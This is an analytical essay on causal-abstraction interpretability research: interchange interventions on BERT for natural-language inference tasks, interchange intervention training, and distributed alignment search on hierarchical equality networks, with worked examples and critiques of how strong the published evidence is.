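Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each of their 648 prompt pairs had a version with negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and a version without it. Attention first moved information about "not" to the position of the negated word. Attention in the middle layers then carried a combined representation to the end of the prompt, where it favoured answers that fit the whole phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". The models also suppressed the negated concept directly, but to a lesser extent.

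These models still often gave the wrong answer. Llama was right on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, although adding "not" shifted its preference in the right direction for 97.4% of the prompt pairs. Restricting attention in the later layers raised its accuracy to 67.8%, so those layers had been overriding a partly correct result. BERT may therefore have responded internally to "not" before fine-tuning, even though it got only 2.2% of the negated MoNLI pairs right.

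Completing a prompt differs from judging entailment, and the 2023 BERT had separable coordinates for "not" at row 9. But if the 2020 BERT had already combined "not" with "elm" by row 3, the swapped vector would have contained part of the negation as well as the word. Swaps between inputs with and without "not" would then often fail, even if BERT labelled both inputs correctly.

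## Does BERT compute the relations between phrases in sentences with several quantifiers?

INFER computes one relation between two words and then either reverses it or leaves it unchanged. The 2021 study tested a longer algorithm, which computes relations between the words of two sentences, then between their phrases, and finally between the sentences themselves. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "successfully realizes parts of" this algorithm's causal structure and that an LSTM shows none of it. The evidence is much stronger for one of the algorithm's 14 intermediate variables, the relation between the two object noun phrases, than for the rest.

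### Sentences with nine slots

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, MQNLI. Every sentence has the same nine slots: quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and the negation is "does not". Each of the other slots has 100 possible words, and the adjectives, the adverb and the negation can be left empty. This gives more than 10^26 possible pairs of sentences. Earlier words take scope over later ones, so "does not kick some rock" means "kicks no rock".

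All the difficulty comes from the quantifiers, the negation and the empty slots. The meanings of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs hardly matter, because two words in the same slot count as equivalent if they are identical and unrelated if they differ. The researchers used an automated theorem prover to label the sentence pairs, and sampled them so that each label applied to a third of the pairs, because otherwise about 98% would have been neutral.

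The total number of times "no", "not every" and "does not" appear in the two sentences is even when the premise entails the hypothesis and odd when the premise contradicts it. A network that only counted these negatives and never answered "neutral" would therefore get 67% right.

### From words to label

The algorithm uses natural logic, which draws inferences directly from the words of a sentence instead of translating it into formulas. Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning defined its seven relations in 2009. The last column shows the label that follows when each relation holds between two whole sentences.

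| Relation | Example | What it means | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch / sofa | they cover the same things | entailment |
| Forward | crow / bird | the first is more specific | entailment |
| Reverse | bird / crow | the first is more general | neutral |
| Negation | human / nonhuman | everything is exactly one of the two | contradiction |
| Alternation | cat / dog | nothing is both, and some things are neither | contradiction |
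| Cover | animal / nonhuman | everything is at least one, and some things are both | neutral |
| Independence | hungry / hippo | none of the above | neutral |

To get from words to phrases, the algorithm needs to know what each pair of logical words does to a relation. Suppose the premise applies f to X and the hypothesis applies g to Y. A lookup table called a *joint projectivity signature*, P_{f/g}, then gives

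relation between f(X) and g(Y) = P_{f/g}(relation between X and Y)

For example, "animal" and "dog" stand in the reverse relation, but "every animal" and "some dog" stand in the forward relation, because if every animal eats, some dog eats. (The algorithm assumes that there are some dogs.)

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* includes a full example. The premise is "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and the hypothesis, with its grammar tidied up, is "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". The algorithm proceeds as follows:

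1. "Tall kid" and "tall kid" are equivalent.
2. "Happily kicks" and "kicks" are forward, since anyone who happily kicks something kicks it.
3. "Rock" and "large rock" are reverse.
4. "Happily kicks every rock" and "kicks some large rock" are forward, because someone who kicks every rock kicks the large ones too.
5. "Happily kicks every rock" and "does not kick some large rock" are in alternation. Nobody can do both, but someone who kicks a single large rock does neither.
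6. If every tall kid does the first of these, no tall kid does the second. The sentences are therefore forward, and the label is entailment.

Steps 1 to 5 give the five phrase relations. Each of the other nine intermediate variables corresponds to one slot. One example is the relation between "rock" and "rock".

### Keeping one variable at a time

Geiger and colleagues tested each of the 14 variables in the tree separately. For each one, they used a reduced algorithm that computes the variable from its words and then gets the label from that variable and the remaining words in a single step. For example, the reduced algorithm for the object noun phrases computes the relation between "rock" and "large rock" but has no separate variable for the verb phrases.

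Suppose the sentences about the tall kid are the base, and a swap replaces their object relation. The four possible values have these effects:

| Object relation from the source | Resulting relation between the verb phrases in step 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | forward | entailment |
| Forward | forward | entailment |
| Reverse | forward | entailment |
| Independence | independence | neutral |

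Only independence changes the label. For example, the source could have "rock" in one sentence and "book" in the other.

Swapping the object relation also leaves the base's quantifiers and negation in place, so the number of negatives stays the same. The algorithm can therefore never predict a change from entailment to contradiction. The label can only switch between "neutral" and whichever of the other two labels fits the base's number of negatives.

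This also distinguishes a location that stores the relation between the object phrases from one that stores the final answer. Geiger and colleagues (2022) give the example "every baker happily eats some stale bread", which contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The relation between the object phrases is forward entailment, so copying its representation into the sentences about the tall kid should leave the label as entailment. If the copied location held the final answer, BERT would output "contradiction" instead.

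The reduced algorithms can't show whether BERT computes each relation from the relations below it in the tree. BERT might store the object relation in one place and the verb-phrase relation in another, but compute the verb-phrase relation directly from the words instead of from the stored object relation. Both reduced algorithms could still pass. To test whether BERT uses the stored object relation, researchers would have to replace it and check that the state at the verb-phrase location changes as step 4 predicts. Geiger and colleagues (2023) later noted that the theory behind the early studies covered only one intermediate variable at a time.

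The separate tests therefore can't fully support the abstract's further conclusion that neural representations "encode the compositional structure" of these examples. Each variable also has its own clique, and the inputs on which BERT seems to use one relation may differ from those on which it seems to use another.

### Which networks learned the task?

The 2019 researchers held back many combinations of phrases from training and tested networks on them, so that memorising the training examples would not help. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

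| Network | Study | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 2019 | 54.0% |
| Separate tree for each sentence | 2019 | 53.7% |
| LSTM | 2019 | 52.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 2019 | 47.3% |
| One tree for both sentences (CompTreeNN) | 2019 | 80.2% |
| The same tree with a more flexible way of combining vectors (CompTreeNTN) | 2019 | 90.3% |
| BiLSTM | 2021 | 46.3% |
| BERT without pretraining | 2021 | about 49% |
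| BERT | 2021 | 88.5% |

The ordinary networks did worse than counting negatives would have. The 2019 LSTM got 98.4% of its training examples right, so it had evidently memorised them.

The two successful tree networks were built to follow the same tree as the algorithm. They combined the vectors for "rock" and "large rock" into one vector for the pair, then combined that vector with those for the verbs and quantifiers. Geiger and colleagues (2019) attributed the other networks' failure to their architectures, mainly because most of them compressed each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two sentences. They hoped that a general-purpose network would one day learn to combine phrases without a tree.

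BERT looked like that network. It reads both sentences together and has no built-in tree, yet it beat CompTreeNN by 8 points. It roughly equalled the best tree network, CompTreeNTN, which had scored 90.3% (with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 points either way) two years before the 2021 abstract called BERT's performance state of the art.

The same architecture without pretraining scored only about 49%, so architecture alone doesn't explain BERT's success. Pretraining can't have helped by teaching BERT what words like "rock" and "book" mean, because the task treats all different words as unrelated. It may have taught BERT how quantifiers and negation behave, or how to match up words in two similar sentences.

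### The object noun phrases stand out

The researchers ran the swaps on 1,000 inputs and scored each variable by the largest clique that contained at least one impactful pair. For the relation between the object noun phrases, BERT's best clique had 383 inputs (38.3%), at row 4, while the LSTM's had 7. Most of BERT's other variables scored between 5% and 21%.

These percentages don't give the share of swaps that succeeded, since even the 383 inputs account for only 14.7% of the million ordered pairs.

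A larger clique for one variable also doesn't necessarily mean that BERT represents that variable better. The object relation is deep in the tree, and later steps can cancel its effect. For example, "Every tall kid kicks every rock" implies nothing about what angry bakers kick, so the label for a pair of sentences with these subjects is neutral whatever the objects are. Such inputs make it easier to build a large clique for the object relation than for a variable near the top of the tree. A low score may also mean that the search missed the variable, a risk that members of the group acknowledge in Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*.

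For the object relation, it is easier to answer one doubt about the 2020 study, that the vector above "elm" might have held only the word "elm". Suppose BERT's row-4 vector held only the hypothesis's object noun. If the base has "rock" in both sentences and the source has "bread" in both, the object relation is equivalence in both examples, so the algorithm predicts no change. But copying the word would leave the base with "rock" in one sentence and "bread" in the other. An entailment or contradiction would then become neutral, and the swap would fail.

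The same thing would happen in almost any swap between two inputs that share an object relation and are not neutral. A clique that came from a stored noun would therefore consist almost entirely of neutral inputs. Only a third of MQNLI is neutral, so the 1,000 inputs would include about 333 neutral ones if the sample was balanced, slightly too few for a clique of 383. A vector that held both object nouns and their adjectives could still pass.

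### Would a slightly different algorithm do as well?

A score of 38.3% would mean more if other algorithms scored much lower. Geiger and colleagues tested alternatives whose intermediate variable covers one word more or one word fewer than the natural logic phrase does. These algorithms group the words in a way that no linguist would, but they can still label every pair correctly because the final step has access to all the other words.

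The object noun phrase relation scored 38.3%, and the two best alternatives scored 37.2% and 35.6%. In a sample of 1,000, those differences amount to 11 and 27 inputs.

The researchers give no error estimates for these figures. If each input belonged to a clique independently of the others, the standard error for 38.3% of 1,000 inputs would be about 1.5 points, which is larger than the 1.1-point gap to the best alternative. This is only a rough guide, because whether one input belongs does depend on the others. The search for cliques adds more uncertainty, since it can miss the largest one and may fall short by more for some algorithms than for others.

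Results also vary between training runs. CompTreeNN's accuracy had a confidence interval of ±7.7 points over five runs. Fine-tuning BERT again might change its clique sizes by more than the gap between the algorithms, so the natural logic grouping, which ranks first here, might not rank first again.

The close scores don't show that BERT follows a rival algorithm either. Algorithms that differ by one word predict the same label for many swaps. If BERT followed natural logic perfectly on some set of inputs, a rival would also do well on the inputs in that set that don't depend on the extra or missing word. Counting successes only on swaps for which the two algorithms predict different labels would distinguish them much better than comparing the sizes of two cliques.

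So the result supports the fairly loose claim that, for a sizeable minority of inputs, something at row 4 carries information about the objects, and BERT uses that information roughly as the algorithm predicts. It is still unclear whether the information belongs to exactly the phrase that natural logic picks out.

### Probes find the relations almost everywhere

Geiger and colleagues also trained probes to predict each variable from each location. As with MoNLI, the probes succeeded almost everywhere. By contrast, heatmaps of how often impactful swaps succeeded at each location showed that success varied greatly by row and column.

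The probe results are more informative for MQNLI than for MoNLI. In MoNLI, a probe could guess the relation from the word "person" in the premise alone. In MQNLI, the fact that the premise's object is "rock" doesn't indicate whether the hypothesis's object is also "rock", so a probe that accurately predicts whether they match must be getting information about both sentences from a single vector.

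A linear probe can't easily compare two nouns. If a vector stored a code for each noun in separate coordinates, no weighted sum of the coordinates could determine in general whether the nouns matched. The 2022 study used a linear classifier that it describes as similar to the earlier probes. If the earlier probes were also linear, BERT had probably done much of the comparison before the vector reached the probe.

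BERT may therefore compute many of these relations and copy them throughout the network. That would explain why probes find them where swaps have little effect, and perhaps why some swaps failed.

The heatmaps also have a weakness. For the object relation, many impactful swaps should change an entailment or a contradiction to neutral. A swap that scrambled BERT's information about the objects might also make it answer "neutral", which is the right answer when the objects don't match. This would appear as a success in the heatmap. The clique score guards against this error, because scrambling would also change the label in many swaps that should leave it unchanged.

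### How much of the structure did the researchers teach?

For this task, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on whole sentences and on pairs of phrases, such as "rock" and "large rock", labelled with the relation between them. Without the phrase pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. They had therefore already trained BERT to compute the variables they later looked for inside it, at least for phrases on their own.

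They added the phrases to make the training set *fair*, which the 2019 study defines as containing enough information for a simple learner to master the task. That learner is given the shape of the tree and memorises what each step does with each possible input. To do this, it needs the result of every step, which whole-sentence labels don't provide.

Geiger and colleagues (2019) explain fairness with a small logical task, which also shows what goes wrong without the intermediate results. Each sentence has the form "if A then B", where A is "true" or "false" and B is "true", "false", "not true" or "not false". The only false sentences are those where A is true and B comes out false. A learner sees four of the eight:

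| Training sentence | Value of B | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| If true then false | false | false |
| If true then not false | true | true |
| If false then not true | false | true |
| If false then true | true | true |

These four rows are enough for a learner who sees the middle column, because they cover both uses of "not" and "if" with every combination of truth values. A learner who sees only the last column could adopt a different rule, that a sentence is false exactly when A is true and the word "not" is absent. This rule fits all four training sentences but gets "if true then true" and "if true then not true" wrong.

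MQNLI's hardest split has the same problem on a larger scale. In 2019, every network, including both tree networks, failed on it without the phrase labels. BERT's drop to 54.5% fits this pattern, so the weakness isn't specific to BERT.

Labels for separate phrases also don't determine how BERT processes a sentence. BERT could learn that "rock" and "large rock" are in the reverse relation when given only those words, yet use some other method to label whole sentences. The training never required it to store the object relation at row 4 or use it to label the sentence. The ordinary networks of 2019 had phrase labels too, but scored only around 50% on whole sentences.

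Even so, the finding is narrower than the abstract suggests. It shows that BERT can reuse relations it has been taught explicitly, but it isn't evidence that BERT discovers them from sentences alone, as a network trained on ordinary inference data would have to.

The 2019 results suggest a way to find out. When the training set covered more combinations, which made the split easier, the tree networks reached perfect accuracy without any phrase labels. If BERT could also learn an easier split from sentences alone, then any phrase relations that interchange interventions found in it would have been learned without phrase labels. The 2022 follow-up also left out the phrase pairs, but it used interchange interventions in training, which teach the structure more directly.

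### What does the comparison with the LSTM add?

The researchers ran swaps only on inputs that BERT labelled correctly, so the scores leave out the cases it got wrong. If the 1,000 inputs were typical of the new sentences that BERT got right, the clique containing 38.3% of them would correspond to about 34% of all new sentences.

The filter disadvantages the LSTM more than BERT. If a network labeled some examples reliably and picked at random among the three labels for the rest, an LSTM scoring 46.3% would get about 19% of the examples right reliably and another 27% by chance, so more than half of its correct answers would be luck. For BERT, the share would be about 6%. Lucky answers are unlikely to come from a consistent set of intermediate relations, so the LSTM would have produced small cliques on new sentences almost regardless of what it had learned.

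The comparison is still helpful because a clique needs only one impactful pair, so even a nearly inactive location can produce one. For the object relation, such a clique could be large, since the relation has four possible values and at least 250 of the 1,000 inputs must share a value. BERT's clique of 383 inputs is larger than this, but not by enough for its size alone to show whether BERT computes the relation.

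The researchers applied the same rule to the LSTM and found no large cliques, which suggests that nearly inactive locations don't often produce them in this way. The LSTM's clique of 7 for the object relation is about the size random outputs would give. With three equally likely labels, a random output would match the algorithm's prediction a third of the time, and swaps in both directions would match a ninth of the time. By the formula for random graphs, the largest clique among 1,000 inputs would usually contain 6.

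The LSTM's tiny cliques therefore support Geiger and colleagues' interpretation, because they make it less likely that BERT's scores come from the rule alone. However, the LSTM may have had no nearly inactive locations among those tested. Replacing one state of an LSTM's running memory can disturb much more than one phrase, whereas some of BERT's vectors may barely affect the label.

Reporting the number of impactful pairs in the clique of 383 would help show whether an inactive location could explain the clique. If the label should change for thousands of its 73,153 pairs, and did, an inactive location couldn't explain those results. CompTreeNN would also be a better comparison than the LSTM, because it solves most of the task and its designers know which vector represents each pair of phrases. Its clique sizes would show what score to expect from a network that combines phrases along the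 tree.

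## Does correct behaviour show that a network has the expected structure?

In 2021, BERT labelled 88.5% of new MQNLI sentences correctly, but the largest clique for any variable covered only 38.3% of the inputs tested. The search may have missed the variables, or BERT may have reached its answers in some other way. Geiger and colleagues (2022) instead chose an algorithm and a location in advance, then trained the network until swaps at that location gave the results the algorithm predicts. They call this *interchange intervention training* (IIT).

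As with INFER and the lookup table, answers alone can't show whether a network has the expected structure. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, with a chain of units that only runs forwards. At a chosen delay, both give each output with exactly the same probability for every input, so no number of trials recording only inputs and outputs at that delay could tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

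### Right for four inputs, wrong for six swaps

The AND network that scored an IIA of 81.25% gives the correct answer for all four possible inputs. Its hidden units are H1 = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and H2 = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and it answers "true" if its output, H1 + H2 − 1, is above 0. The output is −1 when both inputs are false, −0.5 when only the first is true, −0.45 when only the second is true, and 0.05 when both are true.

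Suppose we replace H1 in the base (false, true) with its value from the source (true, false). The algorithm takes "true" from the source and keeps "true" as the second input from the base, so it predicts "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, which gives an output of −0.05, so its prediction is "false".

The table shows the four swaps of H1 for which the algorithm predicts "true".

| Base | Source | H1 from source | H2 from base | Output |
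|---|---|---|---|---|
| (true, true) | (true, true) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 (true) |
| (true, true) | (true, false) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 (false) |
| (false, true) | (true, true) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 (false) |
| (false, true) | (true, false) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 (false) |

The other 12 swaps of H1 should give "false", and they do. Swaps of H2 follow the same pattern, so 6 of the 32 swaps fail. Four of the six land exactly on the threshold, and counting 0 as "true" would raise IIA to 93.75%. (The paper's caption codes false as −1, which also produces six failures but no ties. The outputs it prints use 0.)

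*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that IIA doesn't show where the failures occur. Here the failures all involve swaps among the three inputs that contain at least one "true", and every pair of those three has a failure. The largest clique therefore has only two inputs, (false, false) and one other.

No real input gives H1 = 0.45 and H2 = 0.5 together, so this failure never affects the network's answers. But it counts against the claim that H1 stores the first input and H2 the second, because the network can't reliably combine a value from one with a value from the other.

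### Repairing the network in one step

IIT turns the failed swap into a training example, with the algorithm's prediction, "true", as the correct answer. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly to raise the output.

| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H1's weight on x₁ | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
| H1's weight on x₂ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| H2's weight on x₁ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| H2's weight on x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5512 |
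| Output weight for H1 | 1 | 1.0231 |
| Output weight for H2 | 1 | 1.0256 |
| Bias | −1 | −0.9488 |

(The paper prints H2's new weights in the opposite order, but then the network would answer "true" for (true, false).)

H1 came from the source, where only x₁ was true, so only H1's weight on x₁ changes. H2 came from the base, where only x₂ was true, so only H2's weight on x₂ changes. In a larger network, the two runs share the weights below the swapped location, and each run updates them once.

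Potts (2022) gives the swap's new output as 0.13 in *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*, the slides for a talk on the method. All 32 swaps now succeed, and the four ordinary answers are still correct. Each hidden unit still contains the same small trace of the other input, but the network no longer depends on those traces to get above the threshold.

### Why zero loss guarantees abstraction

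In the same notation as IIA, IIT minimises

the sum over all b and s of Loss(C[V ← s](b), N[L ← s](b))

The loss measures how far the network's output after the swap is from the algorithm's prediction.

The proof assumes that the loss is never negative, and that it is zero only when the network's label matches the prediction. If the sum is zero, every term is zero, so every swap gives the predicted label. This is the condition for the algorithm to be an abstraction of the network, at least for this variable. This condition includes ordinary accuracy, because a swap changes nothing when the base and source are the same input. Perfect IIA over all inputs therefore implies perfect accuracy, but the converse is false, as the AND network shows.

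The algorithm can be an abstraction of the network even when the loss isn't zero, because the loss also depends on how confident the network is. For example, the repaired AND network's new weights are consistent with the standard logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Every swap now succeeds in that network, but the logistic loss on the swap that had failed fell only from 0.72 to 0.63.

The cross-entropy loss that Geiger and colleagues use for their larger networks never reaches zero, since that would require complete certainty. But a total loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, would also guarantee abstraction, because the correct label has more than half of the probability on any swap with a loss below that value.

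The total has to include every possible swap, but MQNLI has more than 10^26 possible inputs, and training uses a tiny sample of them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) invokes the same guarantee for networks that predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, and the same condition applies there.

The guarantee also covers only the locations that IIT swaps. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2 in one step, and a researcher pairs that step with one unit in the network. An earlier unit could compute 3x, and the paired unit could then add 2. Every swap at the paired unit would succeed, even though the multiplication happened elsewhere.

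Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found this problem in *InterpBench* when they used IIT to train small transformers to follow known programs. The transformers reached 100% IIA on validation data, yet swapping parts that had no role in the program often changed the output. They then added a second loss that penalises the network when swapping one of these unassigned parts changes its answer. After this training, swapping those parts or replacing them with their average value had little effect, though setting them to zero could still change the output.

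### Teaching BERT a relation between verb phrases

For MQNLI, Geiger and colleagues chose the relation between the two quantified verb phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". This relation is one level above the object noun phrases, which had produced the best clique in 2021. They assigned it to the vector above the premise's verb and tried layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. (The section heading in their paper says MoNLI, but the data are MQNLI.)

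They trained BERT on 500,000 pairs of whole sentences, without the phrase pairs that had been essential in 2021. For IIT, they used 50,000 of these sentence pairs as bases and gave each 20 sources, aiming for 10 that should change the label. With too few label-changing sources, BERT could satisfy much of the objective by ignoring the swapped vector.

They also tried data augmentation, which makes the same swap in the words instead of the vectors. Suppose the base is "every baker eats some bread" followed by the same sentence, and the source is "some kid kicks every rock" followed by "some kid kicks some chair". Augmentation produces "every baker kicks every rock" followed by "every baker kicks some chair", with the label "neutral". IIT leaves the base sentences unchanged, replaces the vector above the first "eats" with the one above the first "kicks", and trains BERT to answer "neutral".

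With IIT at layer 6 or later, both accuracy and IIA were close to 100%. Accuracy was lower when the researchers applied IIT to the first few layers, probably because the vector above the verb did not yet contain enough information about both phrases. With augmentation, accuracy was also essentially perfect, but the paper describes IIA as "very low".

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation had an advantage on accuracy, because it creates phrase combinations that the difficult training set deliberately leaves out. But IIT also gives BERT information that sentence labels lack, since its targets come from running the algorithm on new combinations of values. Both methods reached near-perfect accuracy, so BERT can solve the task without keeping the relation in the vector above the verb.

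What "very low" means depends on how they scored the swaps. They describe the score as the percentage of cases in which the swap "produced a same change in output" as in the algorithm. A vector with no effect would score zero if they counted only swaps that should change the label, but about 50% if half of the swaps should have left the label unchanged, as in training.

Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on two other tasks. In one, a network sees four handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the other three is the answer. IIT raised accuracy from 0% to 93.9% on a test set with digit placements held back from training. In the other, a network turns commands such as "push the small red circle" into a series of moves. IIT raised accuracy from 41.7% to 65.7% on a combination of size and shape held back from training.

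### What does a low score at a chosen location mean?

Geiger and colleagues conclude from the MQNLI results that "IIT is necessary for an interpretable model with high-performance". The evidence doesn't establish this, because they measured IIA at the vector where IIT had trained BERT to store the relation, and the augmented BERT was not trained to store it there.

The network might have used a different algorithm, perhaps one that never computes a relation between verb phrases. Or it might have computed that relation but stored it above the object noun or CLS, or in several vectors at once. The vector above the verb could also have held the relation along with other information that later layers needed, so that replacing the whole vector disrupted both.

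The digit task suggests that the choice of location matters a great deal. With augmentation, the network reached 90.9% accuracy and 92.0% IIA, even though it had no training on swaps. Its layers keep information from each quarter of the image in roughly the same place, so the researchers could predict where each digit would be. BERT can move information to any token, so choosing a location in advance involves much more guesswork.

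The untrained AND network could also pass in different coordinates. Its two hidden units together determine both inputs, for example

x₁ = (0.5H1 − 0.05H2) / 0.2225

A researcher could recover x₁ and x₂ this way, replace x₁ with the source's value, and convert the result back into H1 and H2. The hidden state would then match one produced by a real input, and the network labels every real input correctly, so all 32 swaps would succeed without any training. No rotation of the two units achieves this, so some swaps would still fail under DAS. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* makes a similar point about its own AND network, where a rotation is enough, and calls the negative result from single neurons "spurious". However, a successful test proves less when researchers have more freedom to choose the coordinates.

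An algorithm can also match a network at more than one location. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms on every group of neurons. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, each at more than one location. If they had tested an algorithm at only one location, they could have wrongly rejected it.

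For the augmented BERT, a search over other tokens and layers, like the one in 2021, would have been a better test. A high score elsewhere would show that BERT could have learned the relation from examples, without training on swaps. Low scores everywhere would make it more likely that BERT uses a different algorithm.

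## Do networks that solve the hierarchical equality task compute the two equalities?

A fine-tuned BERT can keep a relation in any of hundreds of vectors, so a failed search says little about it. The hierarchical equality task needs only a small network with 16 or 32 neurons in each hidden layer, and a search can cover a whole layer at once. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is

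(w = x) = (y = z)

AABB is true because both pairs match, and ABCD is true because neither does. ABCC is false because only the second pair matches. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* concludes that a trained network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm" for this task. The paper's evidence is better than the evidence for BERT, and some of it is stronger than the perfect score the paper emphasises.

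### A task for chimpanzees

The task comes from research on animals. In one form, an animal sees two identical objects, AA, and has to match them with another identical pair, BB, that shares no object with the first. The psychologist David Premack suggested in 1983 that this requires a kind of symbolic abstraction that only language makes possible.

In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) review the mixed results since then. In 1997, Thompson, Oden and Boysen reported that chimpanzees without language training could judge relations between pairs if they had first practised on single pairs. Crows could also do this after training on simpler tasks. Preschool children struggle with one version of the task, yet infants succeed at others. Bees can learn to match single objects after a small number of trials.

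In a parallel dispute about neural networks, Gary Marcus argued around 2000 that standard networks could not learn even simple equality in a way that extends to new objects. Geiger and colleagues agree with him about networks in which each object or property has its own input unit. The weights attached to a unit that is always 0 during training never change, so when a new object switches that unit on, the network relies on weights that are still random.

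They avoided this by giving every object a random vector, so all input units were active for all objects. They then tested the networks only on objects that had not appeared in training.

### Learning equality by subtraction

A network with one hidden layer can check whether two objects are equal by subtracting. Suppose the objects are a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 2). Four hidden units compute 3 − 1, 1 − 2, 1 − 3 and 2 − 1 and replace negative results with 0, which gives 2, 0, 0 and 1. These add up to 3. The total is 0 if the objects are identical and positive otherwise.

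Geiger and colleagues used a solution of this kind to show that equality is learnable in principle. They then trained networks from examples. The table shows roughly how many examples the best settings needed to reach near-perfect accuracy when the object vectors were purely random.

| Task | Network | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | one hidden layer | over 1,000 |
| Two pairs | one hidden layer | nearly 100,000 |
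| Two pairs | two hidden layers | over 20,000 |
| Two pairs | single-pair network, used three times | under 2,000, after training on single pairs |

The last network applies the same weights to (w, x), then to (y, z), and then to the two resulting hidden vectors. It scored above chance before training on any four-object examples. But the researchers built the tree into it, so it must process the pairs separately. The ordinary network with two hidden layers receives all four objects together and could reach its answers in some other way.

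The networks' internal representations were not examined in any of these experiments. Geiger and colleagues cite the interchange interventions on BERT and remark that someone could say their own networks had probably learned symbols too, but they ran no such interventions on their own networks.

The January 2023 theory paper by Geiger and colleagues includes swaps on an equality network. Its objects are a triangle, a square and a pentagon, so there are 81 possible inputs. Two neurons in the second hidden layer stand for each equality, and all the swaps succeed, including the 531,441 that take the two equalities from two different sources. However, interchange intervention training had made the network follow the algorithm, so this example, like the hand-built adder, illustrates the theory but is not evidence of what networks learn on their own.

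### Three candidate algorithms

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* used ordinary training to teach networks with three hidden layers the task from 1.92 million examples. The networks then labelled unseen vectors perfectly. Each object was a vector of 4 numbers in the network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 numbers in the one with 32.

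They compared three high-level models, all of which solve the task. One computes both equalities and then compares them. Another computes only the left equality, w = x, and does everything else in a final step. The third copies the first object, w, and computes the whole answer in the final step.

Suppose the base is AABB and the source is ABCD. The answer for both is true. If the source's left equality replaces the base's, the first pair counts as different and the second as the same, so the answer should become false. Swapping at a location that has no effect, or that holds only the final answer, would leave the answer true. If the four kinds of input are equally common, both types of location score 50% over all swaps. This gives the task a clear baseline, which MoNLI and MQNLI lacked in some cases.

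The table shows the IIA that DAS reached by learning a rotation of each layer. The ranges cover both network sizes and different numbers of coordinates per variable.

| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Left equality only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| First object only | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |

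Whole-neuron alignments did much worse than DAS at layer 1, reaching at most 0.73 for both equalities. If this network stores the two equalities, it spreads them over shared neurons.

### Equalities or just objects?

An IIA of 1.00 at layer 1 does not by itself show that the network has computed anything. Suppose layer 1 only passed the objects along, with w and x in one set of coordinates and y and z in another. Swapping the first set would replace the whole first pair. The later layers would then solve the task for the source's first pair and the base's second pair. This would give the output the algorithm predicts, so IIA would be 1.00 even though the network had not compared any objects by layer 1.

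This is possible in the setting that scored 1.00, which gave each equality 8 of the 16 coordinates, exactly enough to hold two objects of 4 numbers each.

The same network's lower scores, 0.88 with one coordinate for each equality and 0.97 with two, are more convincing. One or two coordinates can hardly hold 8 independent numbers in a form the next layer can use, but one is enough to hold a total like the one in the subtraction example.

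The results for the first object also count against simple copying. If layer 1 had passed w along in its own coordinates, swapping those coordinates would have given the third model a score close to 1.00, but it scored about 0.50. Layer 1 may still hold some information about w. If it has already compared w with x, though, replacing that information would not change the result of the comparison.

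The researchers base their conclusion on the splitting test they also used on BERT. They searched half of the left equality's coordinates for the identity of w. The scores were 0.50 and 0.51, whereas BERT's relation had split almost perfectly. The equality result adds little to the first-object result, because DAS had already failed to find w in the whole layer, so it was unlikely to find it in part of the layer. The test also covered only w, not x or a combination of the two.

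One such combination matters because the coordinates may hold how far apart the two objects are. In the subtraction solution, every matching pair produces 0, but the differences vary from one mismatched pair to another. Swapping those differences would work as well as swapping the word "different", but a search for w alone could still fail.

The earlier behavioural results contain a hint of this. The network that reused its single-pair weights had to compare the hidden vectors of two pairs. If every mismatched pair gave the same vector, two mismatched pairs would have had identical vectors and should have been easy to compare. Geiger and colleagues found that they remained the hardest kind of input. This is only suggestive, because that network had a different design and training history.

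Causal abstraction permits a graded quantity of this sort, since many states of a network may translate into one value of a variable. In that sense, it is reasonable to say that the network implements the algorithm. However, the tests do not establish the paper's further claim that the relations are "entirely abstracted from the entities". The objects in a pair were either identical or unrelated random vectors, so the swaps never included a pair of nearly identical objects. A useful further test would take the source state from such a pair and check whether the network treats the objects as fully different.

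### Why the scores fall by layer 3

A rotation could not have scored well at layer 3 whatever the network had learned, so the low scores there are not evidence of where the network combines the two equalities.

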